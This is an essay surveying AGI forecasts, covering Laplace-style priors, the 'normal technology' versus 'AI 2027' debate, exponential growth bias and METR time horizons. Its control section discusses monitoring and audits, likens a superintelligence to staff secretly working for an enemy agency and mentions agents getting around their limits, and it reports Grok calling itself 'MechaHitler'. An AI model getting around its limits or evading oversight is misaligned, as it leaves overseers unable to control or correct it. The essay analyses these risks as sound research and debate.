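Even the simplest forecast of AGI's arrival depends on such choices. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for estimating the chance of an event using only the number of past successes and failures. The rule assumes that every trial has the same unknown chance of success, and that before the first trial every value of that chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After *n* failures and no successes, the chance that the next trial succeeds is 1/(*n* + 2).

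If we count each of the 70 years since AI research began in earnest in 1956 as a failed trial, the chance of AGI in the next year is 1/72. The chance of ten more failures in a row is 71/72 × 72/73 × … × 80/81, which simplifies to 71/81. The chance of AGI within ten years is therefore 1 − 71/81, or about 12%.

That modest-looking figure rests on an assumption that was very optimistic at the start. In 1956 the same rule would have given AGI a 50% chance in the first year and a 91% chance in the first decade. A more cautious prior (the probabilities a person starts with before looking at the record) might give AGI a 1 in 300 chance in the first year. After *n* years without AGI, the chance for the next year is then 1/(300 + *n*), and the chance of AGI in the ten years after 70 such years is 1 − 369/379, or about 2.6%.

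Seventy years of failure barely change the cautious prior's estimate, which falls from 3.2% for the first decade to 2.6% for the next one. Laplace's prior is much more sensitive to the record, and therefore to the start date. Someone who thinks that serious attempts began in 2012, when neural networks started to win image-recognition contests, has seen only 14 years of failure. Laplace's rule then gives a 40% chance for the next ten years, whereas the cautious prior gives 3.1%.

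Tom Davidson explored these choices in his *Report on Semi-informative Priors* (2021) for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He rejected Laplace's prior for the reason above and considered first-year chances between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, with 1 in 300 in the middle. After 70 years without success, that range gives a chance of between 0.9% and 5.6% that AGI is developed in the next decade. He chose the range by looking at how long researchers had taken to reach other ambitious goals, how often technologies had transformed work and society, and how long mathematicians took to settle well-known conjectures. The method therefore still faces the reference class problem, because somebody has to decide which of these AGI resembles.

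Davidson also questioned whether to count trials in years. A year in which researchers train systems with vastly more computing power than before seems more likely to produce AGI than a year in the 1970s. Suppose, for illustration, that the computing power behind the largest AI systems has grown tenfold 20 times since 1956 and will grow tenfold five more times in the next decade. If each tenfold increase is a trial, Laplace's rule gives 1 − 21/26, or about 19%, instead of 12%. The estimate rises because the coming decade contains more trials than an average past decade. Davidson's overall estimate, which gave weight to several ways of counting, was about 8% by 2036. Counting in years with the 1-in-300 prior would have given about 4%.

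All of these calculations leave out, by design, what AI systems can do. They assume that each unit of research has the same chance of producing AGI, so a year with a major advance but no AGI counts as a failure like any other. Their estimates above for the next ten years run from 0.9% to 40%, so they are a useful check on claims that AGI within a decade is impossible or certain. They can't settle a disagreement between people who say 5% and people who say 40%, because that disagreement is about evidence the calculations leave out.

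### Is AI a normal technology?

The best-known dispute over where AI belongs began in April 2025, when the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*. According to the journalist Derek Thompson's *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), they grouped AI with electricity, the car and the internet. Two weeks earlier, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research within a few years and become far more capable than people. Members of the group, including the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025).

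In a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor say they expect AI to have profound effects even though they call it "normal", and they reject the label of AI sceptics. *AI as Normal Technology* allows for AI far more advanced than today's, which led one critic to ask *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, since such systems would be AGI or close to it. That is a fair objection to the title, but it doesn't address the argument that AI affects the world only when people deploy it, and that people can therefore shape its effects however capable it becomes.

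Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* points out that a major difference between the two accounts is where progress happens. In *AI 2027*, researchers develop superintelligence in relative isolation inside a laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor instead expect each advance to depend on experience with products that people use. They make separate claims about what AI will be able to do, how fast people will adopt it and whether people can control it, and evidence for one claim may have little bearing on the others.

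### What AI will be able to do

The AI Futures Project expects AI to begin improving itself within two to ten years, which would make most present limits irrelevant. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that their thesis, that AI's impact will be slow, does not depend on capabilities stalling. They found it strange that interest in their essay surged after the August 2025 release of GPT-5, an OpenAI model that disappointed many users. They think neither a weak release nor a breakthrough should change how convincing the thesis is.

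However, they do make some claims about capability, such as that AI learns slowly wherever mistakes have serious consequences. A chess program can play millions of games against itself in hours, but self-driving cars took over two decades to develop because developers could not let them crash freely. The AI Futures Project answers that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the delay reflects how much data present systems need rather than a fixed limit on how fast driving can be learned. The reply shows that faster learning is possible, but it overstates the difference between teenagers and AI, since a teenager has already had sixteen years' practice at seeing, moving and predicting what other people will do.

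Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading others to act against their own interest. They believe chance limits how well anyone can do at these tasks and that skilled people are already near the limit. The AI Futures Project objects that someone writing in 1980 would have put the limit at the level of professional pundits, whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock's "superforecasters" later surpassed. Narayanan and Kapoor respond that human ability includes what people can do with their tools, so it rises as the tools improve.

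That response makes the prediction hard to test, because AI can hardly ever beat a human team that may use the best AI available. The original wording allowed only "simple automated tools", and a fair contest would have to keep that limit. The claim about persuasion is also narrower than it looks, because a system could out-argue champion debaters without getting anyone to act against their own interest.

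Evidence from 2026 favours rapid progress in capability. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, AI systems often reach the top of leading benchmarks within two years of the benchmarks' release, and prediction markets and models based on computing power now put AGI in the 2030s. This does not refute the thesis that deployment will be slow. But Narayanan and Kapoor concede, in a footnote to their guide, that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of systems helps to build a better one. The share of AI research done by AI is therefore a better test of their view than benchmark scores. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests that planners should reconsider their longer timelines if that share exceeds half.

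### How fast people will adopt it

In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan divides the route from invention to impact into methods, products, early adoption and adaptation. Each stage has its own delays, as it did with electricity. He warns that testing a model does not show whether products built on it are useful. Kapoor and Narayanan had earlier examined about 50 uses of prediction software in decisions about individuals, such as estimating the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Most relied on statistical methods that were decades old. One hospital tool for detecting sepsis seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice.

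The AI Futures Project calls these examples a relic of the 2010s, when an institution had to buy a specialised system and train its staff. Workers can now open a chatbot without asking anyone. The group cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI at least several times a week.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply in AI as Normal Technology that citing such figures confuses access with use. Most doctors in an American Medical Association survey used AI, but this included having it transcribe their notes. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Nearly a year after ChatGPT gained models that reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of its users chose them on a given day. The two surveys of doctors presumably asked different questions, and "clinical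 decisions" could mean anything from checking a dose to choosing a treatment.

By May 2026 the wider economy looked much as Narayanan and Kapoor had expected. Thompson agreed with them about jobs because economic growth was average, American unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in some occupations that seemed vulnerable to automation. The business surveys of 2026 found that AI use was widespread but shallow.

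This evidence does less to distinguish the two views than it seems to. The AI Futures Project's forecast depends mainly on adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies already want to use AI, face little regulation and know the technology best. They could automate much of their own research while most hospitals and factories changed very little and national employment figures barely changed. Slow adoption elsewhere would refute *AI 2027* only if AI research itself depended on that adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor believe it does, but the AI Futures Project disagrees.

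A 2026 essay, *AI is not normal technology*, disputes the inference that AI must be like past technologies if its impact is gradual. Its author, who writes as oliviahelens, grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right about the labour market in 2035, but thinks AI may still change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology did. The objection is logically sound, because a technology can spread as gradually as electricity did and still do things electricity never did. Even if earlier technologies are a good guide to how fast AI will spread, they may not be a good guide to its dangers.

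### Whether people can control it

Narayanan and Kapoor think that people can control AI without solving alignment, the problem of giving a system aims that match human ones. They would rely on audits, monitoring and strict limits on what each system can access, and they do not think this would be especially hard. The AI Futures Project agrees that such measures matter while AI is close to human level, and accepts that they might work indefinitely if AI had only minimal intelligence and did not act as an agent. But it compares a superintelligence to a foreign intelligence service. Good passwords keep out ordinary criminals, but an agency that faces enemy spies must also consider whether its own staff are working for the other side. The two sides therefore disagree about control largely because they disagree about how capable AI will become.

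Narayanan and Kapoor also expected that a system which took instructions too literally would fail its early tests, long before anyone trusted it with important decisions. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began calling itself "MechaHitler" on the social network X after the company had told it to avoid political correctness. xAI briefly took it down. The episode is good evidence that a developer may skip the tests, but weaker evidence that one would do so with a dangerous system, such as one running a power station, because Grok was only writing posts.

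The comparison with past technologies is less reassuring about misuse. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. They base their optimism about misuse instead on the balance between attack and defence. Programs called fuzzers, which feed software unexpected inputs until something breaks, have for years found security flaws on a scale no person could match. Anyone could download them, but defenders gained the advantage because they had better access to the systems they were testing. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier transitions were painful, and that in the internet's early years 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites.

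They report that in 2026, models anyone could download trailed the best ones by at most a few months, so restricting access to the best would gain little time. This supports their preference for resilience, which means strengthening hospitals, power grids and other likely targets. But they also report that the American federal government had by then taken no concrete action, even on transparency and auditing, which both camps support. Resilience depends on competent government, so this inaction makes it a less reassuring defence.

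Fuzzers are also a poor guide to controlling AI that pursues its own aims, because a fuzzer never hides what it has found. Evidence about controlling such AI has to come from how capable AI agents behave when their limits keep them from reaching a goal. Every agent that gets around its limits weakens the claim that control without alignment is easy.

### Past alarms that proved false

Many people instead class AI with frightening novelties that turned out to be harmless, such as the coffee houses that Charles II of England tried to close in 1675 because he accused them of spreading sedition. In *Desperately Trying to Fathom the Coffeepocalypse Argument* (2024), Scott Alexander asked what such a story could prove about AI. A single false alarm shows only that alarms can be false, which nobody denies. Showing that the alarm about AI is probably false would require a base rate, which means also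 counting the alarms that proved justified. For example, Alexander Fleming correctly warned in 1945 that careless use of penicillin would breed resistant bacteria.

Even a complete count would be hard to interpret, because people sometimes act on a warning and prevent the harm it predicted. Chemists warned in the 1970s that certain gases in spray cans and refrigerators would destroy the ozone layer. Governments agreed to phase the gases out in 1987, and the worst damage never happened. Someone who looks only at outcomes might record this as a false alarm.

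The choice of reference class can also determine the answer. The AI Futures Project recounts how, in March 2020, the economist Tyler Cowen described two schools of thought about the new coronavirus. "Growthers" extended the curve of infections and expected a pandemic. "Base-raters" observed that the world seldom changes quickly and doubted the worst forecasts, even when they could not say what was wrong with them. The base-raters had a good record in ordinary times, but they were comparing March 2020 with all months when they could have compared it with months in which a fast-spreading virus was already circulating. The AI Futures Project admits that it picked a case in which the alarm was right, and it mentions the 1910 panic over Halley's Comet as a false alarm. A single example of either kind can't show whether alarms in general deserve belief.

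Narayanan and Kapoor deny that the risk of an AI catastrophe has any useful reference class. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they had earlier argued that governments must set priorities, and compared the risk to alien invasion, which governments do not worry much about. *AI as Normal Technology* calls a risk speculative if further research might show that it was zero all along, as happened with an asteroid that astronomers briefly gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Narayanan and Kapoor do not count nuclear war as speculative. The AI Futures Project replies that forecasters disagree widely about nuclear war too. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 below 16%, and another quarter put it above 40%.

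Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a probability nobody can justify should not settle policy by itself. But not knowing whether a risk is zero is no reason to treat it as zero, and astronomers kept watching the asteroid because they did not know whether it would hit. Someone who rejects every reference class for AI catastrophe also cannot cite past cases, such as coffee, as reassurance about AI.

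Human extinction raises a further difficulty, because nobody would survive to observe it. Suppose that each of ten past technologies had a 10% chance of killing everyone. People would survive all ten in about 35% of possible histories, and historians in all of those would find that no technology had ever caused extinction. Some philosophers hold that our survival is therefore no evidence of safety, because nobody could have observed anything else. Others reply that it is still evidence that the technologies were harmless, because survival would be certain if they were and only 35% likely if each had a 10% chance of killing everyone.

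This difficulty applies only to disasters that leave no witnesses. If new technologies often came close to ending humanity, some should have killed a tenth of the population, and the survivors would have recorded it. History contains very few such cases. Their rarity is evidence that technologies whose failures vary in size seldom come close to ending humanity. It is weaker evidence about AGI if the main danger is a system that either remains under control or takes control completely.

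### A disagreement about history

The political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that people disagree about AI's future mainly because they hold different views of how history works. They call those who expect AGI to transform society transformationalists and those who doubt it sceptics. Strong transformationalists think this change is inevitable, while weak transformationalists think it is only probable. Strong sceptics think nobody can usefully predict technology over the long term. Weak sceptics will make such predictions but dispute the rate of growth or the models behind it.

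Fisher and Severini identify three questions that everyone in the debate must answer, if only by assumption. The first is whether intelligence can exist outside biology and whether people could recognise it. The second is how much of the past to extrapolate from. Some futurists start with the Big Bang, while the economist Daron Acemoglu refuses to forecast AI's effects more than ten years ahead. The third is whether innovations will arrive faster than obstacles to further innovation. If obstacles multiply faster, technology stagnates. If both increase at the same rate, growth stays steady, and if innovations increase faster, growth accelerates without a clear limit.

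Sceptics and their opponents can both be misled by historical patterns. The physicist Theodore Modis, a prominent sceptic, believes that growth of nearly every kind eventually levels off. In 2005 he fitted a curve of this kind to internet use and expected it to settle at around 72%, but in the United States it is now about 92%. On the other side, the philosopher Nick Bostrom rejected the grand historical laws of earlier futurists and relied on surveys of experts. Fisher and Severini suspect that the experts based their answers on those same laws. About 68% of the respondents came from conferences organised by the researchers who ran the surveys.

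Fisher and Severini conclude that transformationalists have the heavier burden of argument because they must defend machine intelligence, the constancy of historical change and continued exponential growth. This is true of people who call the transformation inevitable, but someone who merely thinks AGI is likely need not defend all three, because AGI could arrive during steady growth as long as enough progress was still to come. Anyone confident that AGI will not arrive this century also has to assume something about how history will go.

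*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* independently supports their diagnosis, noting that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about AGI even when they share a definition. But Fisher and Severini go too far in suggesting that these questions may never be answerable. How quickly AI companies automate their own research, and whether advances in that research depend on customers' experience, are facts about this decade. Narayanan and Kapoor have taken part in several efforts to find indicators that both they and the *AI 2027* team would accept. They complain that the two sides cannot even agree on how fast AI is spreading now, which somebody could measure.

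## Do people misread how fast AI is improving?

Figures on how fast AI is improving only help readers who can work out what they imply. A quantity grows exponentially if it multiplies by the same factor in each equal period, as savings do at a fixed interest rate. Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate how large such a quantity will become. If AI is improving exponentially, people with this bias will underestimate how capable it will become. Others make the opposite error by assuming that rapid improvement will continue.

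### Experiments on exponential growth

In 1975 the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people a pollution index that stood at 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in five successive years, and asked them to predict its value five years later. The index multiplies by about 2.7 each year, so it would reach 22,026 (Timmers and Wagenaar, 1977, *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*). Teichman and Zamir (2022) report that 90% of participants gave less than half the correct answer and two-thirds gave less than a tenth of it.

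People in such experiments answer as if the series kept multiplying, but by far too small a factor. *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* (Wagenaar and Timmers, 1978) reports that the exponent people used was typically less than a fifth of the true one. With a fifth of the true exponent, a yearly growth factor of 2.7 becomes about 1.2, and the pollution index reaches only about 400. Adding the last yearly rise of 93 every year would give 613, so people's predictions can be lower than a straight-line extrapolation. Longer series did not improve the predictions.

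However, a low answer could be reasonable. Five numbers do not determine what comes next, and a participant might expect a government to act before pollution grew another 150-fold. Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, considers the 1975 experiment flawed and warns researchers to scrutinise even their most accepted evidence. Questions with a known answer provide better evidence.

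In 1983 a national survey asked Americans to imagine buying $1,000 of furniture and paying for it in 12 monthly instalments. Stango and Zinman (2007) found in *Fuzzy Math, Disclosure Regulation and Credit Market Outcomes* that over 90% underestimated the interest rate implied by their own guesses about the payments. Someone who expects to repay $1,200 might say 20%, but the true annual rate is about 35%, because the borrower owes the full $1,000 only in the first month. In this example most of the error comes from forgetting that the debt shrinks, so the question is an imperfect test of whether people understand compound growth.

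People who make this error also tend to make costly financial decisions. *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance* (Stango and Zinman, 2009) found that households with a larger bias borrowed more and saved less than otherwise similar households. In Stango and Zinman's 2007 paper, such households paid interest rates three to four percentage points higher, but only on loans from finance companies in years when the government did little to make those companies disclose their rates. The bias apparently does less harm when someone else does the calculation and tells people the result.

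During the pandemic, researchers could study how people perceived exponential growth that everyone was following. In March 2020, Lammers, Crusius and Gast asked Americans how many coronavirus cases their country had had on each of the previous five days (*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, 2020). The average answers formed almost a straight line and understated the growth by 45.7%. Participants guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so they misjudged the growth more than the size of the outbreak.

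Lammers and colleagues then tried to correct the error. In a second study, some participants first read a three-sentence warning that many people forget the spread speeds up, and that American cases were doubling every three days. Their estimates curved upwards more than other participants' did, but still not enough. The warning may have helped partly by supplying the doubling time. The third study avoided this problem by giving everyone the current number of cases and the doubling time before they predicted the number 15 days later. Participants who first estimated the number for four intermediate dates, three days apart, gave final estimates 173% higher than those who answered at once. In both studies, the corrected group also supported social distancing more.

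Earlier attempts to correct exponential-growth bias had mostly failed. *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption* (Levy and Tasoff, 2016) found that about a third of people in a nationally representative American sample ignored compounding altogether, and that a simple graph did not help. Lammers and colleagues suggest that people were readier to learn in 2020 because the threat from the coronavirus was personal and constantly in the news. Education offers little protection. *Intuition and exponential growth* (Schonger and Sele, 2021) found the bias in highly educated people who knew about it, and participants in *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (Cordes, Foltice and Langer) greatly overestimated the accuracy of their answers.

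None of these experiments asked anyone to extrapolate a trend in AI. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) attributes complacency about AI to people's habit of extrapolating linearly, but it relies on general remarks by the physicist Albert Bartlett and by Kahneman. The idea is plausible, and scored forecasts of AI progress test it more directly. If people treat AI as they treated the virus, they may overestimate what AI could do a few years ago and underestimate how much it has improved since.

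### METR's time horizons

The best-known measure of that improvement comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an organisation that tests AI systems. Its original study used 170 tasks, mostly in software, ranging from small everyday steps to research problems that take an expert about eight hours. METR estimated how long each task takes a skilled person and recorded which tasks each model completed. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

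METR finds a model's time horizon by fitting a curve, which *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) describes. The curve can be written as *p* = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*), where *p* is the model's chance of completing a task, *t* is the time a person needs for it, *h* is the model's time horizon, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *β* is 1, a model with a one-hour horizon has an 80% chance of completing a 15-minute task and a 20% chance of completing a four-hour one. The horizon doesn't measure how long the model itself takes.

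| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The first four figures come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). METR corrected its method in March, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. The last two appear in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) and in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

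METR first estimated that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *Time Horizon 1.1* gives a doubling time of 131 days when measured from 2023 and 89 days when measured from 2024. In May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute put the doubling time for METR's stricter 80% horizon at 4.2 months. If growth were exactly exponential, the doubling time would be the same from any starting year, apart from measurement error. The shorter recent figures suggest that progress sped up, though they rest on fewer models.

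Going from one-hour tasks to tasks that take a working month (167 hours) requires about 7.4 doublings of the time horizon. That would take about 30 months if the horizon doubles every four months, and 52 months if it doubles every seven. Someone who sees the horizon rise from 30 minutes to an hour in four months might instead expect it to grow by another 30 minutes every four months. At that pace, reaching 167 hours would take more than 110 years.

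Two recent models allow a rough check on estimates of the doubling time. GPT-5's horizon was 214 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6 came out six months later. If horizons doubled every seven months, the later model's would be about six and a half hours. Doubling every four months would give about 10 hours, and doubling every 89 days about 15. METR measured about 12 hours. One pair of models can't establish a rate, but anyone who relied on the seven-month figure would have expected roughly half the horizon that METR found.

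METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. It estimates the task length at which a model fails half the time, which requires enough tasks that the model often fails, and the best models now complete most of the long ones. Above 16 hours, a flattening in METR's chart could therefore be caused by the tests, and a continued rise would depend heavily on the few longest tasks. If the trend continues from 16 hours in March 2026, it will reach a working month between early 2027 and early 2028, but METR would need longer tasks to confirm this.

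Charts of this kind usually have a logarithmic scale, on which each step up the axis multiplies the value and exponential growth appears as a straight line. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs* (Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene, 2022), 521 people extrapolated straight lines accurately but often guessed too low for exponential curves. A reader who extends the straight line on a logarithmic chart gets the arithmetic right, but may not notice that they have assumed the growth will continue.

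### Curves that stop

In 1904 the historian Henry Adams inferred a "Law of Acceleration" for technology in general from coal output, which had been doubling about every ten years. He later extended the law to human thought and, as Fisher and Severini recount, predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. If coal output had kept doubling every ten years after 1900, it would have grown about 4,000-fold by 2020, but it grew roughly tenfold. Adams wrongly assumed both that coal output would keep growing at the same rate and that thought would grow as coal did.

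Many quantities that look exponential are in the early part of an S-curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off near a ceiling. Imagine two quantities that both start at 1. One doubles every period without limit. The other follows an S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000 and equals 1,000/(1 + 999/2^*n*) after *n* periods.

| Periods | Exponential | S-curve |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 7.9 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 |
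| 7 | 128 | 114 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 |
| 13 | 8,192 | 891 |

After five periods the two curves differ by about 3%, far less than the uncertainty in a time horizon. They separate clearly only as the S-curve nears half its ceiling. Early data therefore cannot show whether there is a ceiling or how high it is.

Ge and colleagues fitted an S-curve to METR's data for leading models up to November 2025. Its steepest point, where an S-curve is halfway to its ceiling, fell on 6 June 2025. GPT-5 came out two months later with a horizon of 214 minutes, so the implied ceiling was at most about seven hours. Claude Opus 4.6 exceeded that ceiling in February 2026, the same month the preprint came out.

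Ge and colleagues' S-curve fit the existing data much better than METR's exponential did, largely because of how they measured the fit. They minimised errors in minutes, so a three-minute error for GPT-4, whose horizon was 3.5 minutes, counted the same as one for a model with a two-hour horizon. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, which gives equal weight to proportional errors. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not fair.

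Ge and colleagues also offer a model in which overall ability depends on the product of two components, each following its own S-curve. One is the basic ability that an AI model gains from more data and greater size. The other is reasoning, the ability to work through a problem in steps, which companies began training explicitly in 2024. The researchers estimate that basic ability passed its steepest point in November 2024 and that reasoning would do so in June 2026. Their projection stays close to METR's until July 2026 and then levels off. METR's current tasks are a poor test of this projection because the best models had reached the limit of what those tasks can reliably measure before July.

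The inventor Ray Kurzweil has long used a similar picture to reach the opposite conclusion. He accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, but his "law of accelerating returns" is that a new one takes over as the old one levels off, so overall progress stays exponential. He extrapolates this trend to predict that human and machine intelligence will merge in the mid-2040s. Ge and colleagues also think that a series of breakthroughs can sustain exponential growth, but they expect growth to stop if the breakthroughs do. New computing technologies have often arrived in time to replace old ones, but this does not guarantee that the next one will, and calling the pattern a law hides the assumption that it must.

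The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2017) used the word "exponentialism" for the habit of expecting exponential growth everywhere. He had once made the error himself while raising research money at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, when he showed sponsors that the storage in a $400 iPod had doubled every year, from 10 gigabytes in 2003 to 160 in 2007. At that rate it would have reached 160,000 gigabytes by 2017, but the largest iPod then held 128. Once an iPod could hold a person's whole music collection, few customers would pay for more.

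Brooks gives three reasons why such a trend can fail. The technology may reach a physical limit, customers may stop wanting more, or the growth may never have been exponential. He thought the third applied to AI. The sudden success of deep learning, the method behind most recent AI, had taken thirty years to arrive, and no physical process guaranteed that similar advances would follow at regular intervals.

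He was right that no law guarantees them, but the time horizons METR has measured for models released since 2019 have risen far more regularly than his picture of isolated events would suggest. This regularity has a partial explanation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that growth in computing power follows from the economics of hardware, and that AI performance has improved fairly predictably with scale. These causes make the trend more trustworthy than a line through five iPods. They also suggest how it could end, since companies can't multiply their spending on computers forever.

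Every exponential ends, but knowing this is little help in predicting whether one will end soon or last for decades. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chipmaker Intel, had only four data points when he predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year for ten years. The growth lasted about fifty years, though the doubling time lengthened to more than two years. Brooks had five data points for the iPod, and that trend ended almost at once.

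Someone who knows what will limit a trend can forecast it better than someone who only extrapolates it. The United States had about 200,000 coronavirus cases at the end of March 2020. If cases had kept doubling every three days, there would have been more than 200 million by the end of April, well over half the population. The confirmed total was about one million. Forecasters could have foreseen that the doubling would slow within weeks, because the virus would run out of people to infect and people would change their behaviour. To make the same case about AI, a critic would have to name a limit, such as money, electricity or data, and estimate how many more doublings it allows. People already complete projects that take a month, so the length of such projects is not itself a barrier.

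### From a longer time horizon to AGI

Even if a trend continues, it does not show when AGI will arrive. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) extends the trend in the length of tasks AI can complete, which doubles every seven months, and concludes that AI will be roughly 5,000 times more capable than GPT-4 by 2030, though it grants that the trend may not apply to real-world tasks. GPT-4 could complete tasks of 3.5 minutes, and 5,000 times that is about 290 hours, or seven working weeks. An AI system that could do seven weeks of skilled work would be very important, but we would not say that an engineer who can finish a seven-week project is 5,000 times as capable as one who can only answer a short question.

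Inferring progress toward AGI from time horizons requires further assumptions. Most of METR's tasks involve software, whereas AGI would have to match people at most cognitive tasks, including many that are harder to score. The usual horizon is also based on a 50% success rate. If *β* is 1 in the formula above, a model with a 16-hour horizon is 99% reliable only on tasks shorter than ten minutes. The ten-minute figure extrapolates the curve a long way, but an employer who can't easily check the work would care more about it than about the 16-hour horizon.

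AI's economic effects also depend on deployment, and a longer time horizon does not shorten deployment delays. Brooks saw factory computers still running software from 1990 because nobody wanted to disturb a system that worked, and a large maker of factory controls told him it aimed for three software upgrades every twenty years.

The curve could also make AGI look further away than it is, because recursive self-improvement could speed up progress beyond anything in METR's data. Besides the share of AI research done by AI, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* gives planners a second signal: AI completing software projects of several weeks without help. Planners can watch for this without assuming that the curve will continue.

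## What do an AI system's successes and failures show about how close AGI is?

A trend in test results is only as informative as the tests, and people often judge AI from a single result, such as a won game or an absurd mistake. Such results are easier to interpret if we distinguish performance, which is how a system does on a given test, from competence, the underlying capacity the test is meant to measure. A student can perform well by copying answers, or perform badly because of panic despite knowing the subject. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) defines competence in a way that also suits machines, as a system's computational capacity to meet the standard for a task under ideal conditions.

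Mistaking a shallow success for competence makes AGI seem closer than it is, and mistaking an accidental failure for incompetence makes it seem further away. Psychologists guard against both errors when they test people. Millière and Rathkopf observe that researchers who test language models, programs that learn by predicting the next word of a text, almost always use the distinction between performance and competence to discount successes. They suspect that these researchers reasonably want to avoid anthropomorphism, the attribution of human traits to a system without sufficient evidence. In linguistics, critics have used the distinction to dismiss language models altogether, arguing that the models only capture patterns of usage. In *Language Models as Models of Language*, Millière (2024) considers this premature because experimenters can control what a model learns from and alter its internal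 workings to see what it has learned about grammar.

### Four ways to overrate a success

*Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2021), describes four fallacies that she believes make even experts overconfident about AI. One is the belief that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence, so that every impressive program is a step towards AGI. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called this the first-step fallacy, and his brother Stuart compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. People have described the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's quiz-playing system Watson, and GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, as steps towards AGI.

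A monkey that climbs a tree gets a little closer to the moon, but climbing can't take it much further. Whether an AI system's success counts as a step towards AGI similarly depends on how far its method can go. Deep Blue relied on very fast search and on rules for evaluating chess positions, and little of that helped anyone build a machine that could hold a conversation. GPT-3, by contrast, was clearly a step towards much more general systems. Companies built its successors largely by enlarging the same kind of network and training it further, and those successors write software and solve competition mathematics. This doesn't prove that the method leads all the way to AGI.

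The next fallacy Mitchell describes is assuming that a task is as easy or hard for a machine as it is for a person. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that it was comparatively easy to make computers play draughts like an adult, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. This is now known as Moravec's paradox. He attributed it to evolution, which had refined perception and movement over a billion years but had added deliberate reasoning only recently. Because the older skills work without conscious effort, people don't notice how complicated they are. The AI pioneer Herbert Simon once claimed that everything interesting in cognition takes longer than 100 milliseconds, the time a person needs to recognise their mother, yet computers could not recognise faces well for decades.

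The AI researcher Richard Ngo agrees that people underrate Moravec's paradox, but he points out that, by the same reasoning, mathematics and physics might turn out to be easy for machines, as chess and Go did. People would then be wrong to treat scientific research as the last thing AI will learn. An obvious objection is that mathematics is open-ended, whereas chess and Go have fixed rules and a small board.

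Recent results in mathematics support Ngo. FrontierMath is a set of problems ranging from undergraduate to research level. When its hardest tier came out in July 2025, the best AI system solved about 5% of it. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch AI, which runs the test, corrected many of the problems in between. The test also doesn't measure the ability to find questions worth asking, which is much of a mathematician's work.

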